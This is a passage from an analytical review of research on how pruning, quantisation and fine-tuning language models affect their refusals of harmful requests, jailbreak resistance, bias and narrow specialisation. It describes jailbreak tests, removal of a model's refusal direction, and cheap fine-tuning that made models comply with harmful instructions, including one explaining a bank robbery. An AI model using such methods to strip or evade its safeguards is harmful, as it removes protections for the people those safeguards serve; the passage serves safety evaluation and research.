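A badly damaged model can look safe because it no longer produces a usable answer to anything. Hasan and colleagues guarded against this by counting an answer as a refusal only if the model declined the task and gave no relevant information. If the model tried to help and failed, they counted the jailbreak as a success. (Automated graders can get this wrong: von Rad and colleagues show one that labelled a refusal as harmful because of its unusual spelling.)

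LLaMA-2 Chat also kept most of its abilities. At 20% sparsity its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 48.3% to 47.5%, and its score on school maths problems from 19.7% to 18.2%. Its score for finding a number in a long document barely changed, from 52.2% to 52.0%, so it had not just lost track of the harmful request inside a long prompt. At 30% sparsity the losses were larger, with a maths score of 15.5%, yet refusals went down. Lost ability is therefore a poor explanation for the gain in refusals at 20%.

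Over-refusal is harder to rule out. Hasan and colleagues did not test harmless requests that sound harmful, and ordinary knowledge and maths tests wouldn't reveal a change in how the model handles them. Without a refusal rate for such requests, it is impossible to calculate d′ and tell whether the pruned model is better at distinguishing them from harmful requests or just refuses more readily.

### Sharper attention and artificial prompts

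Hasan and colleagues think pruning acts as regularisation, which stops a model from relying too much on quirks of its training data. They offer two more specific explanations for why this would help against jailbreaks, both based on measurements of LLaMA-2 Chat.

One is that pruning sharpens attention. A jailbreak surrounds a harmful request with other text, and a model that attends less to the surrounding text may recognise the request more easily. To measure sharpness, they calculated the entropy of the attention each token pays to the tokens before it:

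entropy = −Σ a_j · log a_j

Here a_j is the share of attention that goes to token j. The entropy is zero if all the attention goes to one token, and about 0.69 (with natural logarithms) if two tokens share it equally. Pruning lowered the average entropy by less than 0.035.

They then measured how much of the attention paid by the words of the harmful task went to other words of the same task:

share = attention from task words to task words / all attention from task words

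This share rose with pruning and peaked at 20% sparsity, just as refusals did. The match is suggestive, but the effect is tiny. Every plotted value, across all categories and sparsities, lies between about 2.6% and 3.3%. Four levels of sparsity are also too few to show that one causes the other. The entropy results fit less well, because they level off after 20% while refusals fall sharply.

A better test would sharpen attention directly and leave the weights alone. *Attention Slipping* (2025) does this by dividing the attention scores by a number below one before the model converts them into shares, which makes the largest shares larger. The paper reports that this makes jailbreaks succeed less often and suggests two reasons. Attention may concentrate on the harmful request, which triggers a refusal, or on the surrounding text, so that the model misses the request and gives an answer that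 is useless to the attacker. Hasan and colleagues would have counted the second outcome as a successful jailbreak, so it can't explain the gain they found. The experiment makes their explanation more plausible, but it doesn't show that pruning sharpens attention enough to matter.

Their other explanation is that a pruned model is more sensitive to artificial text. They measured this with perplexity:

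perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token)

A perplexity of 25 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 25 equally likely options. Hasan and colleagues took harmful tasks that had similar perplexity in the original and the 20% sparse model, then put them inside jailbreak prompts. These prompts consistently had higher perplexity in the sparse model than in the original. Hasan and colleagues conclude that pruning helps the model detect unnatural prompts.

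That conclusion goes too far. Higher perplexity means the model predicts the text less well, and nothing in the experiment links this to refusing. Pruning also raised perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text, from 6.94 to 7.16 at 20% sparsity and to 7.26 at 30%, where refusals were falling.

To support the broader idea that pruning acts as regularisation, they fitted linear regressions to artificial data with correlated inputs and used Wanda to delete 30% of the coefficients. Prediction errors on new data fell in 11 of 12 settings, but by about 2% at most. Wanda can evidently remove some noise from a simple model, but this doesn't show how pruning affects refusals, because a linear regression has no similar behaviour.

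*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) makes the opposite argument, that safety behaviour depends on small, specialised weights, which pruning deletes as noise while the ability to write fluent text survives. If this fully explained the effect of pruning, refusals should start to fall as soon as pruning begins. In LLaMA-2 Chat they rose first, which suggests that the lowest-scoring tenth or fifth of the attention weights did not carry much of its safety training. The fall in refusals at 30% pruning is consistent with both accounts.

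### Later studies and higher sparsity

*Compressed but Compromised?* (2025), a study of jailbreaks on compressed models, comes closest to independently confirming the results of Hasan and colleagues. It found that pruning at 10–30% increased resistance to jailbreaks, as did quantisation down to 4 bits, while heavier compression left models more vulnerable. Hasan and colleagues also found a gain followed by a loss, but their turning point was somewhat different, since LLaMA-2 Chat was already less resistant than the original at 30%. A developer therefore can't assume that a level of sparsity that is safe for one model is safe for another.

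In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) used Wanda to remove half the weights of Llama-2-7B Chat and Llama-3-8B Instruct, with general instructions as calibration data. They tested the pruned models on 100 requests from AdvBench and counted an answer as a failure if it contained no typical refusal phrase.

| Failures to refuse | Original | Half the weights removed |
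|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, plain requests | 16% | 17% |
| Llama-2, adversarial text added | 9% | 24% |
| Llama-3, plain requests | 1% | 4% |
| Llama-3, adversarial text added | 1% | 13% |

Chhabra and Khalili left out the usual chat formatting for the plain requests, which probably explains why the original Llama-2 did worse on them. At 50% sparsity, the models still refused nearly as many plain requests as before, but they had become much easier to attack. The pruning method also mattered. When Chhabra and Khalili deleted the smallest weights instead of using Wanda, Llama-2 failed to refuse 60% of plain requests.

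Chhabra and Khalili also examined how the pruned models refuse. Earlier researchers had found that refusal in chat models depends on a single direction in the vectors that pass between layers. They calculated this direction by subtracting the average vector for harmless requests from the average vector for harmful ones. Removing the direction mostly stops the model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. Chhabra and Khalili found such a direction in every compressed model they tested, so pruning had not destroyed the mechanism.

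However, pruning had changed the direction. The cosine similarity between the directions before and after pruning was 0.90 in Llama-3 and 0.54 in Llama-2, compared with at least 0.99 after quantisation. Some of the change in Llama-2 may come from the measurement, because the best direction in the pruned model came from a different token. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that process images as well as text, where pruning generally keeps the internal circuits but rotates and weakens the features those circuits use.

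At this sparsity, an intact refusal rate is little evidence that a model is safe in other respects. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024) compared five compression methods on eight aspects of trustworthiness and found clear losses after 50% pruning, while 4-bit quantisation preserved the original model's behaviour. *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) found that compression could make a model's output less toxic but more biased.

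### What light pruning is worth to a company

The pruning in these experiments would barely cut deployment costs. Attention holds about a third of the weights in LLaMA-2-7B, so pruning 20% of those weights removes only about 6% of the model. The deletions are also scattered, so they do little to reduce memory use or delay. The two-in-four pattern runs faster, but its sparsity is fixed at 50%, well above the range in which refusals improved.

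None of the evidence answers this objection. Hasan and colleagues tried pruning the feed-forward networks, and all layers together, but safety improved less than when they pruned attention alone. This is a bad sign for expert pruning, since experts are feed-forward networks and companies delete a quarter or half of them at once. The case that refusals stay intact is stronger for 4-bit quantisation.

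Pruning seems to improve resistance to jailbreaks only at low sparsity, but Chhabra and Khalili's results suggest that models can keep refusing plain harmful requests well beyond that range. That may be enough for a coding assistant inside a company, where few users are likely to attack the model, but it is not enough for a public chatbot.

The age of the models remains a problem. Hasan and colleagues tested three models from 2023, and Llama-3-8B is from 2024. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a large mixture-of-experts model from 2025 or 2026, the kind for which pruning saves the most memory. Chhabra and Khalili say it is unclear whether their findings carry over to that design.

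## The view that pruning for cost weakens refusals

None of the usual pruning scores includes a term for refusals, and a coding model's calibration text is mostly about code. The tests a company runs before releasing the smaller model are also mostly about code, and few of them would show that the model now refuses less often.

Pruning preserves the abilities that developers measure, but they seldom measure refusals, so a model can lose its refusals while its measured scores stay high. This argument against pruning doesn't establish that it will destroy refusals, since the weights behind them might survive by luck or because they also help with writing code. The case also requires evidence that pruning reduces refusals in practice and that ordinary tests miss the loss.

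### Deleting layers from four small models

The clearest evidence that pruning weakens refusals comes from Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*. They deleted whole layers from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. In each model they chose the layers with the lowest Block Influence, which are those that least change the direction of the vectors passing through them.

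| Model | Layers | Layers deleted, counting from 0 | Share deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 12, 13 | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 13–16, 24–26 | 25.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 24 | 6, 20–22 | 16.7% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 8, 13 | 12.5% |

The cuts differ because Dhoka and colleagues wanted damage they could still measure. When they removed four of Llama's 16 layers, five of the six abilities they tracked fell to chance level.

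Those abilities were producing structured output (data in a specified format), calling functions, following instructions, solving school maths problems, answering knowledge questions and refusing unsafe requests. The refusal test had 100 unsafe prompts and 100 benign ones. The team counted a response as a refusal if one of 27 stock phrases appeared in its first 300 characters.

The four models refused between 66% and 97% of the unsafe prompts before pruning and between 29% and 51% afterwards. Dhoka and colleagues measured this before any further training, so the pruning alone caused the drop.

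Other abilities suffered more. The table shows retention, which is the pruned model's score divided by the original's.

| Ability | Llama | Qwen | SmolLM2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Structured output | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Instruction following | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Knowledge | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
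| Knowledge, corrected for chance | −0.05 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| Refusal | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Refusal, corrected for chance | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.64 |

The uncorrected refusal figures look reassuring, but they are misleading. The refusal score is the average of two shares: unsafe prompts refused and benign prompts answered. A model that refuses everything scores 50%, and so does a model that refuses nothing. Llama's original score was 83%, so even a model with no judgement at all would have a retention of 0.60. The correction subtracts the chance score from both numbers:

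corrected retention = (pruned score − chance score) / (original score − chance score)

SmolLM2's refusal score fell from 74% to about 57%, so its uncorrected retention is 57/74, or 0.77. The chance score for refusals is 50%, so only 7 of the original 24 points above chance remain, and the corrected retention is 0.29. The chance score is 25% for knowledge questions with four options and zero for the other four abilities, where the correction changes nothing.

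For refusals, the corrected figure also shows how much of the gap between a model's refusal rates on unsafe and benign prompts remains after pruning, because the refusal score exceeds 50% by half that gap. SmolLM2 kept 29% of it. This helps settle whether a pruned model is answering everything more readily or has become worse at telling requests apart. The original Qwen refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of benign ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.9. The pruned model's d′, calculated from the published scores, is around 0.5, so Qwen had lost most of its ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

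The scoring may exaggerate this loss. A badly damaged model can decline in words missing from the phrase list, or write nonsense, and either would count as not refusing. One of the researchers labelled 240 responses by hand and agreed with the phrase matching on 92% of them. The matching missed about one refusal in eight, which is too few to explain a fall this large unless it missed many more refusals from pruned models. The researchers did not check whether the answers to unsafe prompts contained anything harmful.

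The results give less support to the claim that refusals disappear without warning. After correction for chance, only instruction following was damaged less on average than refusal, out of six abilities. A developer who tried the pruned models on function calling would have seen at once that something was wrong. Damage from a lighter cut could be harder to notice. With one layer deleted, Llama kept at least three quarters of its uncorrected score on everything except maths, where it kept 35%. Developers also usually follow severe deletions with healing, a short training run to restore lost performance. In this study, healing restored much of the function calling but did not always restore the refusals.

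Refusals fell in the experiment even though 21 of the 126 examples Dhoka and colleagues used to calculate Block Influence came from a safety set that mixed harmful prompts with harmless ones. The result also doesn't fit the simplest version of the argument, in which refusals disappear because they were missing from the calibration data. Block Influence is an average, so a layer can score low even if its small changes decide whether the model refuses.

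### Harms that ordinary tests miss

Evidence for the missing warning comes mainly from research on other harms. In an early comparison, *Beyond Perplexity* tested four pruning methods and three quantisation methods on Llama-2 and Tülu-2, a version of Llama-2 trained to follow instructions, using the 7- and 13-billion-weight sizes of each. It measured bias, toxicity, truthfulness and the treatment of different dialects, but not refusal.

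Pruned models began to behave noticeably differently from the originals once about 40% of their weights were removed, while quantised models mostly kept their abilities and existing biases. When quantised to half its size, the larger Tülu-2 scored 56.7% on a broad knowledge test and 55.6% on a truthfulness test. With half its weights pruned instead, it scored 51.3% and 44.4%. The pruned version scored about 5 points lower on knowledge but 11 points lower on truthfulness, so a developer who checked only knowledge would have underestimated the difference between the two methods.

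Toxicity scores could be even more misleading. When the researchers removed the smallest weights, toxicity scores fell almost to zero at high sparsity because the output was no longer readable English and the automated grader classified it as harmless. Unreadable output was less likely to mask bias, which they measured using questions with a fixed set of answers. Bias stayed level or rose under the other three pruning methods, even as accuracy fell. One 8-bit quantisation method also raised Llama-2-13B's score for age bias by 9.4 points, although the model's overall bias score barely changed.

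Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, looked for cases where a pruned model behaves worse but still scores normally on a standard quality check. They pruned three chat models with between 3.8 and 9 billion weights, and asked each version 12,148 questions that didn't give enough information to answer. A question might mention an old and a young job applicant, then ask which one is bad with computers. The model could pick the stereotyped person, the other person or "unknown", and "unknown" was always correct.

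The table shows what happened when they used Wanda.

| Model | Stereotyped answers, original | Stereotyped answers, 50% sparsity | Rise in perplexity, 50% sparsity | Stereotyped answers, 70% sparsity | Rise in perplexity, 70% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 51.9% | 3.5% | 40.5% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.5% | 6.5% | 46.5% | 33.2% | 657% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9% | 14.4% | 27.6% | 38.1% | 337% |

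Mistral at 50% sparsity matches the argument's prediction. Its perplexity barely rose, so a developer who relied on that measure would have approved the model. But stereotyped answers had become 84% more common, and Mistral now gave them well above the one-third rate expected from random guessing.

The results for the other two models are much weaker support. At 50% sparsity, these models gave no more stereotyped answers than before pruning, although their perplexity rose far more than Mistral's. At 70%, their perplexity was high enough to be an ample warning. Gemma's answers were also split almost evenly between the three options, which looks more like guessing than prejudice. Rath and Maliakkal stress that the models pruned to 70% sparsity gave at least one stereotyped answer to between 47% and 59% of the questions that the original models had never answered with a stereotype. However,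 they asked each question five times, and a model that guessed afresh each time would give at least one stereotyped answer to 87% of the questions.

The pattern in Mistral has been called a "Smart Pruning Paradox" because Wanda preserved fluency better than deleting the smallest weights did, but produced more stereotyped answers. In Phi at 50% sparsity, by contrast, Wanda left the share of stereotyped answers near its original level, while deleting the smallest weights raised it to about a third.

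Rath and Maliakkal suggest that Wanda keeps the weights that are most active on ordinary text and discards those a model needs for rarer behaviour, such as withholding judgement. The same reasoning should apply to refusing harmful requests, which is also a rare form of restraint. But they did not test this explanation on individual weights, and it doesn't account for the results for Gemma and Phi at 50% pruning. Their claim that pruning is more dangerous than quantisation is also weaker than it looks, because it relies on other researchers' figures for different models. *Beyond Perplexity* provides better evidence on that point because it applied both methods to the same models.

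### Specialising a model without pruning it

A company that wants a cheaper coding model may prune it, then fine-tune it by training it further on a small set of coding examples. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals by itself. If the finished model refuses less than the original, the company can't tell which step caused this unless it tested the pruned model before fine-tuning it.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) drew attention to the problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They tested Llama-2-7B Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the answers. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, was enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful instruction. More surprisingly, fine-tuning on harmless data from Alpaca or Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions with answers, also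 weakened the safeguards, though by less. The researchers suggested that the model might lose what it learned in safety training, or that training it to be helpful might conflict with that safety training.

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on a much larger scale. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with between 8 and 32 billion weights, using only harmless data, and measured how often each version complied with 288 harmful requests. Compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138. For example, the original Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to rob a bank, but after training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, it gave an answer that began with planning the robbery.

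Whether refusals weakened depended heavily on the type of training data. In the main experiment, which covered seven of the models, Cao and colleagues trained 21 versions on each dataset. Refusals weakened in all 21 versions trained on Alpaca, 18 of those trained on Dolly and 15 of those trained on Code-Alpaca, a set of programming instructions. They weakened in only three of those trained on school maths problems, all three made from the same model, and in none of those trained on medical exam questions. A company that makes a coding assistant therefore faces one of the higher risks, because ordinary programming instructions can weaken refusals.

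But training on narrow tasks isn't always safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B became substantially less safe after standard fine-tuning on the same kind of maths problems. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, though, Llama-3.1-8B complied with no more than 1.4% of harmful requests after that training. The two teams may have used different training settings. Chance also plays a part. Cao and colleagues trained each combination of model and data three times, and compliance differed between runs by as much as 26 percentage points.

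Cao and colleagues used probes to test whether the models had forgotten what counts as harmful. A probe is a simple classifier applied to a model's internal vectors, here used to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained the probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last token before the answer, the versions with weaker refusals kept a median of only 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests. The fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but this distinction no longer led to refusals as reliably. Forgetting is therefore a poor explanation, at least for the kinds of request used to train the probes.

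Cao and colleagues did not prune any models, so their results don't show the effect of deletion itself. The pruning results above do isolate that effect, because neither Dhoka and colleagues nor Rath and Maliakkal trained their models between pruning and testing. Pruning and fine-tuning can each do damage, so a company that does both runs both risks. A method such as REAP, which needs no further training, avoids the risk from fine-tuning.

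Deleting weights can even improve refusals if fine-tuning added those weights. In *Safe Pruning LoRA*, Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B Chat on Alpaca by training small matrices of extra weights alongside the original ones. The fine-tuned model failed to refuse 25% of harmful requests. When they deleted the extra weights in the layers where these seemed to conflict most with the model's safety training, the figure fell to 5%.

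### Larger models and other methods

Dhoka and colleagues pruned very small models with one method, and they acknowledge that their findings may not hold for larger models or other ways of choosing what to delete. These limits somewhat weaken the case, since larger models generally lose less to pruning and removing layers is unusually destructive.

But refusals have also weakened under other pruning methods. Wanda reduced refusals in LLaMA-2 Chat at 30% sparsity in Hasan and colleagues' tests, and it made the two models that Chhabra and Khalili tested much easier to attack at 50%.

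For mixture-of-experts models, the most relevant evidence comes from a related way of cutting costs. In *SafeStart*, Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) studied nine such models with up to 57 billion weights. They kept every expert but made the router use only about two thirds of the usual number for each token, which generates answers faster when few people are using the model at once. They sent each model 472 harmful requests, both plainly and inside a jailbreak that forbids apologies and disclaimers, and an automated judge labelled the answers. The table covers the seven models in their main test.

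| Model | Router's weights rescaled to a fixed total | Harmful answers under the jailbreak, all experts | Change with fewer experts | Change on plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | No | 46.6% | +18.4 points | 0.0 |
| OLMoE | No | 24.2% | +9.5 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | No | 43.6% | +6.6 | +3.4 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | Yes | 41.7% | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Yes | 6.6% | −0.6 | −0.6 |
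| Qwen3-30B | Yes | 10.0% | −4.2 | 0.0 |
| Moonlight-16B | Yes | 86.9% | −5.3 | −4.9 |

The three large increases under the jailbreak are statistically significant. The same change lowered scores on a broad knowledge test by less than two points, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. General damage to the model is a poor explanation for the increases, because a 4-bit version of Qwen1.5-MoE lost more accuracy than the version with fewer experts but gave fewer harmful answers than the original.

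The size of the effect depends somewhat on who grades the answers. Two people labelled responses without knowing which version of the model had written them. Counting only clearly harmful answers, they found an increase of 13.6 points for Qwen1.5-MoE and 2.5 points for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, though the DeepSeek-V2-Lite increase could be due to chance.

The second column of the table shows whether a model rescales the router's weights for the chosen experts so that they always add up to the same total. This largely separates the models that got worse from those that did not. Without rescaling, using fewer experts also weakens their combined output. Potraghloo and colleagues tested the two effects separately on the three affected models. Reducing the weights while keeping all the experts increased harmful answers in all three. Removing experts while restoring the total weight increased them only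 in Qwen1.5-MoE.

This makes the results less worrying for expert pruning, where the software usually rescales the router's remaining scores and each token still gets its full number of experts. The newer models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B, did not become less safe at this setting either. However, pruning deletes an expert for every request, while a router that skips an expert for one token can still use it for the next. Potraghloo and colleagues cite a 2026 workshop paper by Szentmiklossy and others as evidence that permanent compression of mixture-of-experts models also degrades safety. Lasby, who led the work on REAP, is a co-author of that workshop paper.

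## The view that a model with fewer capabilities is safer

Refusals matter less if a model has few harmful capabilities. A coding model that has no knowledge of chemistry can't explain how to make a nerve agent, even if it doesn't refuse. A company that removes what a coding job doesn't need may also remove some of what a malicious user would want, so pruning to save money could also make the model safer.

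### The case for narrow systems

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, give both cost and safety as reasons to build narrow models. A smaller network that kept only a general model's coding knowledge would be more efficient. It might also have fewer of the abilities that help people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and might be easier for researchers to understand and verify. More speculatively, a collection of narrow tools might be easier to control, because a system needs a wide range of skills to act on its own in the world. These arguments motivate the research, which tests whether it is possible to make good narrow models at all.

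El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, call a system specialised if outside users can ask it to do only a few things, however large it is inside. They argue partly from software engineering, where engineers divide a complex system into modules with defined jobs so that they can test each one separately. The function SHA-256, for example, only turns files into short fingerprints, which has let cryptographers study it thoroughly for decades. A defined job also makes it clear what access a module needs. A model that only answers requests should have no access to the internet, the file system or the webcam, so that anyone who hijacks it can do only limited damage.

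El-Mhamdi and colleagues also argue that large general models are easier to attack. Developers defend against poisoned training data mainly by discarding outliers, but in a model with many weights, even legitimate data varies so much that poisoned data doesn't stand out. General models also need text from all over the web, which makes malicious or private material harder to find. Pruning probably does little about either problem because it happens after training.

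By this definition, a pruned coding model that still answers whatever users type is a general model that has become worse at most things, not a specialised one. To specialise it, the company would have to restrict what people can ask, which it could do without pruning. El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede that even a module with limited access can be dangerous, since a language model that only answers emails can spread a worm if its replies go out unchecked. The obvious way to misuse a coding model is to have it write malicious software, and pruning for code keeps the skills needed to do that.

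Reviews of AI safety research treat narrowing a model's capabilities as promising but unreliable. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "domain-scoped" systems among the ways to avoid hazardous capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that such methods are not always reliable or competitive in practice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that unlearning, which removes chosen knowledge from a trained model, can make the model substantially safer, but that developers have found it hard to do robustly.

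### Least-privilege language models

Pruning gives every user the same reduced model. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) propose reducing a model separately for each request. They apply the computer security principle of least privilege, under which each request gets only the access it needs, and define privilege as the computation a request can reach inside the network. A filter doesn't reduce this privilege, because the model has already computed the answer that the filter blocks.

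Their design has a monitor that gathers signals about the request, an allocator that turns the signals into a privilege level, and an enforcer that restricts the computation. The enforcer replaces a grid of weights W with two grids, B and A, and uses only part of each:

W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

b_i is the i-th column of B and a_i is the i-th row of A. Each term computes one combination of the inputs and adds the result to the output in one direction. The number of terms, g, is the privilege level. It caps the rank of the grid, which is the number of independent directions its output can take. With all the terms, the sum approximates the original grid. A higher privilege level includes every term of a lower one, so raising g only adds computation. The operator can change g from one request to the next without changing the stored weights.

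This avoids retraining for each request, but the model needs some training beforehand. When Rauba and colleagues split the weights of finished models into such terms and dropped some, the models' predictions became drastically worse. So they fine-tuned the two grids, measuring the error at every step both at full rank and at a randomly chosen lower rank. After about a billion tokens of general text, the models worked at nearly all ranks with only slightly worse perplexity.

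Researchers trained three small models on artificial tasks to see how much ability models lose at low rank. The table shows how much of its full accuracy each model kept when limited to 6% of its full rank.

| Model | Matching brackets | Comparing lengths | Finding a substring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93% | 72% | 78% |
| Pythia-1B | 88% | 97% | 77% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99% | 96% | 97% |

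Performance fell more on harder examples than on easy ones, as an operator would want. But Llama lost almost no performance, so a low privilege level doesn't guarantee a weak model.

The rank doesn't have to be the same throughout the network. Rauba and colleagues lowered it in one feed-forward grid of Qwen2.5-0.5B at a time and tested the model on biology, chemistry, computer science, maths and physics. Most of these changes had a negligible effect, while a few hurt particular subjects. An automated search then combined up to nine of them to maximise

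score = average accuracy on subjects to keep − 2 × average accuracy on subjects to suppress − penalty

The penalty applied to any kept subject that lost more than one percentage point. Beyond that threshold, losing one more point cancelled out a 50-point drop in the suppressed subjects.

The search found settings that suppressed chemistry alone, and others that suppressed chemistry and biology together. Rauba and colleagues describe the effect on other subjects as "no degradation" in one place and "limited collateral damage" in another. The search selected these settings because they preserved performance on the other subjects it measured. The result is little evidence about abilities it didn't measure, such as writing code or refusing harmful requests. A model with half a billion weights also has little knowledge of chemistry to suppress.

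They also checked whether a low rank removes an ability or only hides it. They told Pythia-1B to refuse the bracket problems and write a poem about the moon instead. At a rank of 512 or more, out of 2,048, a probe on the last layer could still extract the right answer. At 64 or below the probe failed too, which suggests that the ability was gone. But a rank of 64 is only 3% of the full rank, and at 6% Pythia still solved 87% of the problems when asked normally. They did not repeat the test on the suppressed chemistry. They argue that repeated querying can't recover a suppressed ability unless the allocator grants more privilege, but admit that adaptive prompting or fine-tuning might.

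The allocator may be a bigger problem. The adaptive versions they tested start at the lowest rank and raise it when the model is unsure of its answer. On the substring task, this kept 90% of Qwen's accuracy at 20% of the full rank on average, although some requests had to go through the model several times. However, uncertainty doesn't indicate harm, so a hard question about nerve agents would also get more computation. For safety, the monitor would have to recognise dangerous requests, which filters already do imperfectly. The method doesn't save memory either, because the full grids must stay loaded for the requests that need them.

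### Why narrow training can fail

A company might avoid this by training a narrow model from the start. Michaud and colleagues found that this approach doesn't work in one case, an artificial task based on parity. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if it contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise.

Each input has four control bits followed by 64 task bits. Each control bit stands for its own fixed group of four task bits, which the network has to learn. If one control bit is on, the right answer is the parity of its group. If all four are on, it is the parity of all 16 task bits in the four groups. Suppose the groups contain 3, 2, 1 and 1 ones. The total is 7, which is odd, so the answer is 1. A network can also compute each group's parity first, giving 1, 0, 1 and 1, and then take the parity of those four bits, which is also 1.

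Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mix of the four simple tasks and the combined one. Within two billion examples, 27 learned the combined task, typically in under 200 million. They trained another 40 on the combined task alone. None learned it in two billion examples, although these networks saw at least as many examples of the combined task as the first 40 did.

When learning parity, a network that has found 15 of the 16 relevant bits still does no better than guessing, so it gets no signal that it is close. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. Broad training lets the network find the small groups first and then combine their parities, probably in its second hidden layer. Networks with only one hidden layer learned the combined task more slowly, and in just 19 of 40 runs. Widening them to have as many weights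 as the deeper networks didn't help; they succeeded in 16 of 40 runs.

If coding skills build on general ones in the same way, a developer can't get a strong coding model by training on code alone and has to start with a general model. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived", and they point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. Their result shows that narrow training can fail, but not how often. It is also a reason to prune, since a developer who has to start with a general model can still cut it down afterwards.

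### Skills that share neurons

Pruning can separate skills cleanly only if they sit in different neurons. Michaud and colleagues tested this on networks that had learned two unrelated families of parity tasks. They wanted to keep the combined task of the first family and lose that of the second. For each neuron they calculated

score = |average error without the neuron − average error with it|

on the task they wanted to keep, then deleted the neurons with the lowest scores. They pruned as far as they could while still being able to restore the wanted task with a little more training. At that point, they could often partly restore the unwanted task as well. The outcome varied with the random numbers used to start training, and in some networks the unwanted task was gone for good.

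Some neurons had high scores for tasks in both families. Ordinary training does nothing to keep a network's skills separate, and it may even favor mixing them. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have neurons, so features have to share neurons.

Michaud and colleagues largely solved the problem in these small networks by changing the weights before pruning. They trained each network for another 10,000 steps on the wanted task alone, adding a penalty to its error:

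penalty = λ × Σ √(sum of the squared weights of one neuron)

The sum runs over all neurons, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the square root, the push toward zero doesn't weaken as a neuron's weights shrink, so the weights of neurons that contribute little to the wanted task reach zero. After this training, Michaud and colleagues could delete more neurons without losing the model's ability to do the wanted task, and they could not restore its ability to do the unwanted one at any level of pruning.

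### Cutting a language model down to Python

Michaud and colleagues then tried to turn Llama-3.2-1B into a model for Python code. They deleted between 50% and 95% of its feed-forward neurons, along with many of the dimensions of the vectors that pass between layers, and trained what remained on Python files. They compared these models with small models trained from scratch on the same kind of data, and with others trained to imitate the larger Llama-3.1-8B.

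For a given size and amount of training data, the pruned models predicted Python text substantially better than either alternative. Michaud and colleagues call this finding tentative because they did not tune the training settings for each model. The design of the comparison also favours pruning, because the pruned models kept some of what Llama had learned in its original training, while both alternatives started with random weights. Even so, a company that can download a general model for free faces the same choice.

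The sparsity penalty also made Llama easier to prune, but it slightly reduced accuracy. Michaud and colleagues dropped the penalty for the main comparison because simply deleting neurons and then retraining seemed more efficient. A company that only wants a cheaper Python model therefore has no reason to use the penalty, even though the penalty was what made the unwanted skill disappear in the parity networks.

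Choosing the deleted parts at random eventually worked about as well as choosing them by score. The scored version started out better, but with half the neurons and a fifth of the vector dimensions gone, both versions recovered to almost exactly the original model's error. Michaud and colleagues take this as a sign that Llama has no distinct set of Python neurons. Inaccurate scores may also partly explain the result. To save computation, the team estimated the effect of each deletion instead of measuring it, and the estimates had a correlation with the true effects of 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for vector dimensions.

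Mixture-of-experts models may separate skills better, since DeepSeek-R1 relied on largely different experts for different subjects in Dong and colleagues' tests.

The biggest gap is that Michaud and colleagues tested their Python models only on Python, as they acknowledge. Their language-model results therefore support the claim that narrow models are more efficient, but not the claim that they are safer. Pei and colleagues pruned DeepSeek-R1 for code, and the pruned model lost much of its science knowledge but still answered 41% of graduate-level questions correctly. Pruning of that kind makes a model less useful, but far from useless, to someone seeking dangerous knowledge.

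### Whether a narrow model can recognise harm

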